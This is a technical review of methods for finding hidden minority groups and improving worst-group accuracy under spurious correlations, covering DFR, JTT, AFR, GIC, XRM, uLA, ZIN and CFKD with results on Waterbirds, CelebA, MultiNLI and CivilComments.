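Class balancing matches DFR on datasets where it happens to give the worst group an equal share of the data, which is a quarter when there are four groups. It changes nothing on MultiNLI. On CelebA, it leaves 16 blond women for every blond man, and its worst-group score is 13 points below DFR's.

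The Waterbirds result comes from the way the dataset was built, so it doesn't prove that group labels are unnecessary. Within each kind of bird, the validation set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. Balancing the classes therefore makes each of the four groups exactly 25% of the data, as DFR does, so the 92.6% and 92.4% come from essentially the same experiment. Even without balancing, retraining on these images reached 88.0%.

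LaBonte and colleagues also took the held-out data from the skewed training set. Class-balanced retraining then reached only 72% to 77% on Waterbirds, depending on the amount held out, compared with 73% for class-balanced standard training. The small size of the held-out set may explain part of the shortfall, because a 5% split has only about three waterbirds on land. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) makes the same objection to the 92.6%, that building a validation set free of the spurious correlation requires annotations. In its own experiments, class-balanced retraining fell well short of DFR in every case.

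The CivilComments result still holds under this check. With 5% of the training data held out and no group labels even for tuning, class-balanced retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 80.7%. The examples must be new to the network. Retraining the last layer on comments it had already seen gave only 61.9%, probably because the network already fits those comments, so changing their weights has little effect.

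LaBonte and colleagues left open why retraining on equally skewed held-out data should help. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found more evidence for better group balance in the held-out data than for their initial suspicion that retraining counteracts neural collapse, the tendency of a long-trained network to give all training examples of a class nearly the same features. Class-balanced retraining can provide this better group balance without group labels. In the CivilComments row, for example, balancing the classes gives each of the four groups between 19% and 31% of the weight.

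### When the score depends on the group

LaBonte and colleagues also tested directly whether the repaired score depends on the presence of the worst group. They took a small held-out set with groups of equal size and replaced most of the worst-group examples with others from the same class, which kept the set's size and class balance the same. For Waterbirds and MultiNLI, they varied two badly handled groups together.

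| Worst-group examples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |
| Standard training, for comparison | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |

On CivilComments and MultiNLI, having forty times as many worst-group examples changed the worst-group score by one point or less. With this kind of repair, a method that found the group perfectly would score about the same as one that missed nearly all of it. On CelebA, the score rose by 28 points, but class balancing with hardly any blond men had already added 17. The score changed most on Waterbirds, although the lowest figure there is unreliable because the held-out set was so small that it contained no worst-group images at that setting.

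### Automatic Feature Reweighting, a middle case

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), the method that uses a trained network's errors on a held-out fifth of the training data, combines them with class balancing. When Qiu and colleagues retrain the last layer on that fifth, they give example $i$ the weight

$$\mu_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}.$$

Here $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in the same class, $\hat p_i$ is the probability the first network gave the correct label, and $\gamma$ sets how much errors count. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one. With $\gamma = 0$, only the class balancing is left. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ gets 42 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat p = 0.95$.

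On Waterbirds, these weights do what class balancing can't. The first two columns of figures follow from the training proportions, and the last is from Qiu and colleagues.

| Group | Share of the data | Weight with $\gamma = 0$ | Weight with $\gamma = 4.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 47.5% | 23% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 2.5% | 31% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 47.5% | 31% |

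With class balancing, the background rule is still right on 95% of the weighted data. Adding the error term lowers this to 54%. In a test with a fixed number of training steps and no penalty, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 increased worst-group accuracy from 72.3% to 84.4%. AFR reached 90.4% when fully tuned, even though its held-out data contain only about 11 waterbirds on land. This is good evidence that the errors carried information about the group.

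In CelebA, by contrast, blond women are the second-worst group and far outnumber blond men, so weighting by error mostly raises the weight of blond women. In the same fixed-step test, worst-group accuracy peaked at 81.1% with $\gamma = 2$ and fell to 61.0% with $\gamma = 8$.

Qiu and colleagues then checked whether a better formula would help by training a small network to choose weights from the class label and the first network's predictions. Its only objective was to give the four groups equal total weight, and it failed. This suggests that predictions and class labels don't contain enough information to separate blond men from blond women. Weights based on the true groups raised worst-group accuracy to 86%, compared with AFR's 82.0%.

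The next table compares the published scores of JTT and AFR with those of class reweighting by Idrissi and colleagues. All three used group-labelled validation data for tuning.

| Dataset | Class reweighting | JTT | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.1% | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 82.9% | 81.1% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | 68.0% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 67.5% | 69.3% | 68.7% |

On CelebA and CivilComments, the scores are not good evidence that either JTT or AFR identified the group. AFR's lead on Waterbirds is more convincing, and its lead on MultiNLI can't come from class balancing. JTT's lead on MultiNLI is doubtful, since Idrissi and colleagues got only 67.5% when they ran it.

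A worst-group score can rise a long way with hardly any shortcut in the data, as in the chest X-ray task that Qiu and colleagues use. The network has to detect pneumonia, and the supposed spurious attribute is which of two collections an image came from. AFR raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 56.0%. But according to the paper's training counts, pneumonia appears in 9.5% of the images from one collection and 8.9% of those from the other. If those counts are right, knowing an image's source barely helps predict its label. The network probably failed on pneumonia because it was rare, and a method could correct that without finding any group within the class.

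### Do more accurate groups give better repairs?

Comparing several sets of inferred groups under the same repair is a fairer test. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, did this with their own method, GIC, which trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute. GIC needs a second dataset with different group proportions and minimises

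$$H(y, \hat y_s) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat y_s)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat y_s)\big),$$

where $\hat y_s$ is the predicted attribute, $H$ is the cross-entropy between it and the class label $y$, and this $\gamma$ is unrelated to AFR's. The first term favours attributes that match the label in the training data. The second favours those whose relation to the label changes in the comparison data. For example, 85% of the birds on water in the Waterbirds training set are waterbirds, compared with 22% in the validation set. A perfect prediction of the bird itself would have the same relation to the label in both.

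GIC's recall for minority groups was above 60% on every dataset and above 80% on CelebA and CivilComments. On almost all datasets, its precision was higher than that of EIIL, which looks for the least consistent split, and higher than that of using a standard network's errors to identify the groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy after four kinds of repair, for Waterbirds and then CelebA. Subsampling shrinks the larger groups, upsampling repeats examples from the smaller ones, and Mixup trains on blends of examples from different groups.

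| Source of the groups | Group DRO | Subsampling | Upsampling | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network's errors | 75.6% / 77.2% | 79.4% / 78.5% | 83.8% / 81.5% | 82.1% / 80.6% |
| EIIL | 77.2% / 81.7% | 81.9% / 82.8% | 81.3% / 84.8% | 85.7% / 84.9% |
| GIC | 80.2% / 82.1% | 83.5% / 86.1% | 84.1% / 87.2% | 86.3% / 89.4% |

GIC scored highest in all eight comparisons, sometimes by less than a point, so better groups seem to help when the repair stays the same. But the repair matters about as much as the groups. On Waterbirds, upsampling based on a standard network's errors scored 83.8%, higher than group DRO with GIC's groups. Someone who compared only those two scores would conclude that the errors identified the groups better.

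GIC's advantage on Waterbirds also depends on a comparison set whose backgrounds are balanced within each class. This same feature of the dataset inflates the scores of class-balanced retraining.

Han and Zou also argue that wrong group labels can be useful. On CelebA, GIC's mistakes were mostly short-haired women labelled as men. With resampling, such mistakes do harm by putting more blond women into the group meant for blond men. Han and Zou think they help with Mixup, because a blend with a short-haired person breaks the link between blond hair and a typically female appearance better than a blend with a long-haired man. The evidence for this is thin, since GIC with Mixup scored 89.4% on CelebA against 89.3% for the same kind of repair with the true groups, and the true groups were ahead by 3 points on Waterbirds.

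A strong enough repair can hide differences between discovery methods. On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer on validation data with true group labels nearly erased the differences between versions of ProME's first stage. Wang and colleagues saw the same on CivilComments, where the gap between versions shrank from 10 points to 0.3.

A low score doesn't prove that a method missed the group, either. ProME's score on Waterbirds dropped to 73.8% after refitting on training images, even though it used the true groups. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images compared with 56 on Waterbirds, the same procedure reached 87.6%, close to the 89.4% it achieved with validation data. A method could identify every waterbird on land and still get a poor worst-group score because there are too few of them to learn from.

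## Can hidden groups be found with no group labels at all?

A worst-group score also depends on how the developer chose a method's settings. Most methods described as working "without group annotations" train without them, but their developers still use a validation set with group labels to choose the learning rate, the stopping time and the final saved model.

Garg and colleagues sort methods by where they use group labels. Group DRO needs them for training; JTT, EIIL and DFR need them only for validation data; and GEORGE and ExMap don't need them at all. Comparisons between methods can obscure these differences. Park and colleagues, for example, choose the saved version of every method by its worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to compute, even for methods that otherwise use none.

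### What the validation labels contribute

Liu and colleagues tuned each of three methods twice, once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for worst-group accuracy. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
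| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels in the validation data, JTT loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. All three methods then do worse than standard training, which reached 66.4% and 54.3% when Pezeshki and colleagues tuned it without group labels. The published scores they list for JTT with no group labels at any stage average 58.9% over the four benchmarks, compared with 63.9% for standard training.

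The drop occurs because JTT trades some average accuracy for better accuracy on the worst group. A developer who tunes for average accuracy will therefore tend to pick settings that weaken the correction. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning usually led to weaker regularization and longer training.

A small number of group labels can be enough. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the full validation set, 84.0% with a fifth of it, 86.9% with a tenth and 76.0% with a twentieth. A tenth is 119 images, of which about 13 show waterbirds on land. A twentieth has only about seven, so each one changes the measured accuracy on that group by about 15 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was still 82.2% with a twentieth of the validation set (993 portraits, including about nine blond men).

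Labelling the backgrounds of 119 photographs takes a few minutes, but a developer would do it only if they already suspected that the background matters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the developer has to know about the spurious correlation and use it to define the groups. Pezeshki and colleagues add that anyone with such labels could use them to retrain the last layer directly, as DFR does.

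A validation set can also provide group information without any group labels. Jo and colleagues weight training examples by how well they fit a reference set. They normally use validation data with group labels, and reach 90.9% on Waterbirds. They still reached 89.3% when they used the whole validation set as the reference, ignored its group labels and chose the model by average accuracy. They note that this works if the validation data are representative of the test data. Waterbirds meets this condition because its makers balanced the backgrounds in both sets.

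### Choosing a model by inferred groups

A developer without group labels can infer groups in the validation set and choose the model that performs best on its worst-performing group. GEORGE does this with its clusters. Garg and colleagues similarly tune their classification tree using a substitute for worst-group accuracy.

In tests by Pezeshki and colleagues, group DRO averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks when it used the groups XRM inferred for the training and validation data. It averaged 80.5% with human annotations and 67.7% with only the classes as groups. The inferred groups were less reliable with other repairs. On CivilComments, shrinking the larger groups to the size of the smallest gave 44.6% worst-group accuracy with XRM's groups and 71.1% with human-annotated groups.

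Pezeshki and colleagues also ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with no group annotations. XRM separated planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes from less typical pictures of planes and deer. This suggests XRM can reveal a background correlation that nobody had labelled, although the experiment doesn't measure how much harm the correlation does.

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, propose a method called uLA, which uses a single biased network for both training and validation:

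1. Pretrain a network on the images by *self-supervised learning*, which needs no class labels. One common task is to recognise two altered copies of the same image. (For Waterbirds, they started from a network already pretrained on ImageNet.)
2. Freeze that network and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the class. Treat its predictions, $\hat y_{\text{bias}}$, as a stand-in for the spurious attribute.
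3. Train a second network, starting from the same pretrained one, with its scores adjusted for what the biased prediction already implies about the label.
4. Sort the validation examples by true class and biased prediction, and choose the model with the best average or lowest accuracy over the resulting sets.

The adjusted model in step 3 is

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid \hat y_{\text{bias}})\big),$$

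where $h(x)_y$ is the second network's score for class $y$, $\hat p$ is estimated from the training data, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose the biased classifier uses only the background in Waterbirds. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 3,498 show landbirds and 56 show waterbirds. With $\eta = 1$, the adjustment raises the landbird logit by $\log(3498/56)$, about 4.1, relative to the waterbird logit on every land image. The second network gains little by learning that land suggests a landbird, because the adjustment already accounts for it. To classify a waterbird on land correctly during training, the network has to use the bird itself to outweigh the adjustment. At test time, uLA removes the adjustment and uses $h$ alone.

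The biased network must not become too accurate, because if it fits the labels almost perfectly, its predictions no longer separate the groups and the validation score in step 4 becomes ordinary accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the type of image corruption correlates with the class. The validation score's correlation with test accuracy was 0.82 with self-supervised pretraining and 0.69 with an ordinary supervised network.

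The next table compares worst-group accuracies for models chosen without group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | What it assumes instead of group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.4% | 54.3% | Average accuracy is a good enough guide |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 53.7% | The worst cluster resembles the worst group |
| Classification tree | 88.0% | 86.1% | Early errors come mainly from minority groups |
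| XRM | 88.1% | 89.1% | Networks learn the shortcut before the real task |
| uLA | 86.1% | 86.5% | A linear classifier on general features relies on the shortcut |

The best of these methods come close to group DRO on these two benchmarks. But Waterbirds makes the selection step unusually easy, because its validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. A set of the same size with the training proportions would have about 14.

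### Two minority images to choose by

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested a much harder case, in which the validation set is small and as skewed as the training set. Most of its datasets have 800 training images and 200 validation images. A minority group makes up 1% of the data, so it has only eight training images and two validation images.

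With two images, the measured accuracy on the group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 40% of the group has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 settings that each have a true accuracy of 40%, and their results are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one scores 100%.

Delzer and Bender saw this kind of error. One of the methods they tested, P-ClArC, removes from a chosen layer of the network the direction that represents the spurious attribute. In one version of a hair-colour task with gender as the spurious attribute, the validation score was highest when P-ClArC was applied to layer 1, but the test score was highest for layer 6. They also tested another method, RR-ClArC, on ovarian-follicle images with inferred group labels, and there choosing a model by its validation score was hardly better than choosing at random.

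Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) infers the groups by mapping the features that contributed to each prediction and clustering similar maps. A person then interprets the clusters. On simple drawings in which the background brightness was the spurious attribute, SpRAy recovered the minority groups almost perfectly. It did much worse on portraits in which the opacity of a watermark correlated with smiling. For one minority group of ten images, it returned 30 images, of which only six were correct. It produced no usable labels for the hair-colour task.

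Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender outlined the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew which attribute they were looking for and still needed extensive tuning. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results. In one dataset of tissue images, SpRAy grouped them by a black bar that covered part of some images, rather than by the intended colour difference between hospitals. The bar appeared in only one class, so it could have been a second shortcut, but there were no labels to test this.

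Even correct group labels helped little with so few examples. On the hair-colour task with two minority groups, worst-group accuracy was 38.2% before any correction, 39.4% after group DRO and 35.8% after DFR. For DFR, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images already used to train the network, which probably put the method at a disadvantage.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses no group labels and had the best average group accuracy in six of nine settings. It edits each image until the classifier changes its prediction, and a "teacher" then checks whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Bender also helped to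 develop CFKD.

### Two worlds with the same data

More data would reduce these practical problems, but it would not remove the need for assumptions. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show why with an example in which each image contains a digit with one of two shapes and one of two colours, and has one of two labels. Shape and colour each correspond to a label, and 10,000 images divide as follows:

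| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6,375 |
| Yes | No | 1,125 |
| No | Yes | 2,125 |
| No | No | 375 |

Two different worlds could have produced these counts. In the *shape world*, the label depends on the shape, with 25% random errors, and the colour follows the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. In the *colour world*, the label depends on the colour, with 15% random errors, and the shape follows the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, or 75% overall. In both worlds, shape and colour both match the label in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$ of images, and the other three rows are also the same.

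In the shape world, colour is the shortcut, and it fails on the 1,500 images (1,125 + 375) whose colour doesn't match the label. In the colour world, shape is the shortcut, and it fails on the 2,500 images (2,125 + 375) whose shape doesn't match the label. A procedure given only the images and labels has the same information in both worlds, so it can't determine which set contains the shortcut failures.

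A wrong choice can do harm. Suppose the procedure returns the 1,500 images with mismatched colours and a developer gives them extra weight. If colour is the feature the classifier needs, these images are random label errors, and the extra weight teaches the classifier to ignore colour.

Lin and colleagues built both worlds from handwritten digits. The spurious attribute matched the label in only 10% of test examples. The table gives test accuracies.

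| Method | Shape world | Colour world |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, given the two halves | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM did well in both, because it was given the half of the data each image came from. XRM depended on the same kind of assumption as EIIL in a similar experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues. They also swapped the strengths of the two features, so that shape matched the label 85% of the time and colour 75%. XRM with group DRO then scored 82% when shape was the reliable feature and 40% when colour was, while standard training scored 67% and 75%. XRM therefore discounted the feature that networks learn fastest, even when that feature was the weaker predictor.

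Lin and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever the spurious features are related to the label. In that case, a different process can always produce the same distribution of inputs and labels while making at least one of those features a real cause of the label. To succeed, a method must therefore add an assumption, such as that shortcuts are easy to learn, or use information beyond the inputs and labels.

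### Information that separates the two worlds

The two halves of the data are enough to tell the worlds apart, because only the spurious feature's match with the label changes from one half to the other. In the shape world, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both halves, while colour matches it 80% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second. In the colour world, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both halves, while shape matches it 80% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second.

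Developers seldom have such a clean division, but they often have *auxiliary information*, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. ZIN uses this information, $Z$, to learn a division into $K$ environments:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,\omega}\; \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[R_k(\omega, \Phi) - R_k(\omega_k, \Phi)\big].$$

Here $\Phi$ extracts the features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. $R$ is the overall loss, and $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$, where $\rho(Z)$ defines the environments. The bracket is large when a separate classifier does much better than the shared one, which means the features relate to the label differently in that environment. ZIN looks for the division that makes this penalty largest and for features that keep it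 small.

Two conditions on $Z$ determine whether this can work. If $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains about the label, they are

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every division } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some division } \rho.$$

The first condition requires that $Z$ give no information about the label beyond what the genuine features $X_v$ already give. The second requires that, for each spurious feature $X_s$, the data can be divided using $Z$ into groups where that feature's relation to the label differs. In the shape world, knowing which half an image came from lowers the uncertainty about the label given colour from 0.610 to 0.595 bits and leaves the uncertainty given shape unchanged. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to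 identify the genuine features.

The first condition rules out making $Z$ from the images and labels themselves. Someone who can assign each example freely could put all the images whose shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Shape would then look unstable even in the shape world. EIIL assigns examples freely, so it is not guaranteed to find the right division.

Auxiliary information can be easy to get. Lin and colleagues trained models to predict the relative prices of houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested them on later houses. Using the year of construction as $Z$ lowered the worst test error from 0.67 with standard training to 0.48. But information that looks useful can violate the first condition. When models classified land cover from satellite data in a new region, using location as $Z$ gave 66.1% accuracy and using climate gave 62.5%, compared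 with 58.3% for standard training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate to climate itself helping to predict land cover.

They also tested ZIN on recognising smiles in CelebA, with gender as the spurious attribute. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% both with standard training and for ZIN with one auxiliary attribute. ZIN reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. The seven attributes included blond hair and a big nose, so ZIN still used human annotations, though not of gender. Another was high cheekbones, which may depend on whether the person is smiling and so may violate the first condition.

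By annotating colour rather than shape in the validation set, a developer also specifies that the classifier should not rely on colour. JTT needs only a few of these annotations for tuning, but they provide information that no number of images with class labels alone could.

### When the minority group is absent

In the extreme case, the training data contain no minority-group examples, which *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls a perfect spurious correlation. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, a classifier can label every training image correctly from the background alone. JTT then has no examples misclassified by the shortcut to repeat in training, clustering has no minority examples to separate, and group DRO has no loss to compute for the missing groups. A validation set from the same source doesn't help either.

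Tsirigotis and colleagues tested a version of this problem with photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects. The task was to identify the object's shape. During training, each shape appeared in only some of the six colours, while the test set contained every combination of shape and colour equally often.

| | 2 colours per shape | 3 colours | 4 colours | 5 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
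| Share of combinations seen in training | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Standard training | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

Standard training, JTT and even group DRO, which used the true group labels, scored about the same as a classifier that gets every familiar combination right and every new one wrong. uLA must have classified at least 39% of the new combinations correctly with two colours per shape, and at least 61% with three.

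However, Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's improvement over the other methods to self-supervised pretraining. The improvement did not come from discovering the missing groups, since uLA's biased predictions were a poor substitute for colour. When the researchers replaced those predictions with the true colours, accuracy rose considerably. They describe finding the spurious attribute in this setting as an open problem.

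Of the methods that Delzer and Bender compared, group DRO and DFR need examples from every group. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC can handle one empty group, as long as some class includes images both with and without the spurious attribute. Only CFKD works when the correlation is perfect, leaving every minority group empty, because it can generate the missing images. The teacher still has to recognise that a waterbird remains a waterbird when the background changes from a lake to a forest, even though the training data contain no such images.
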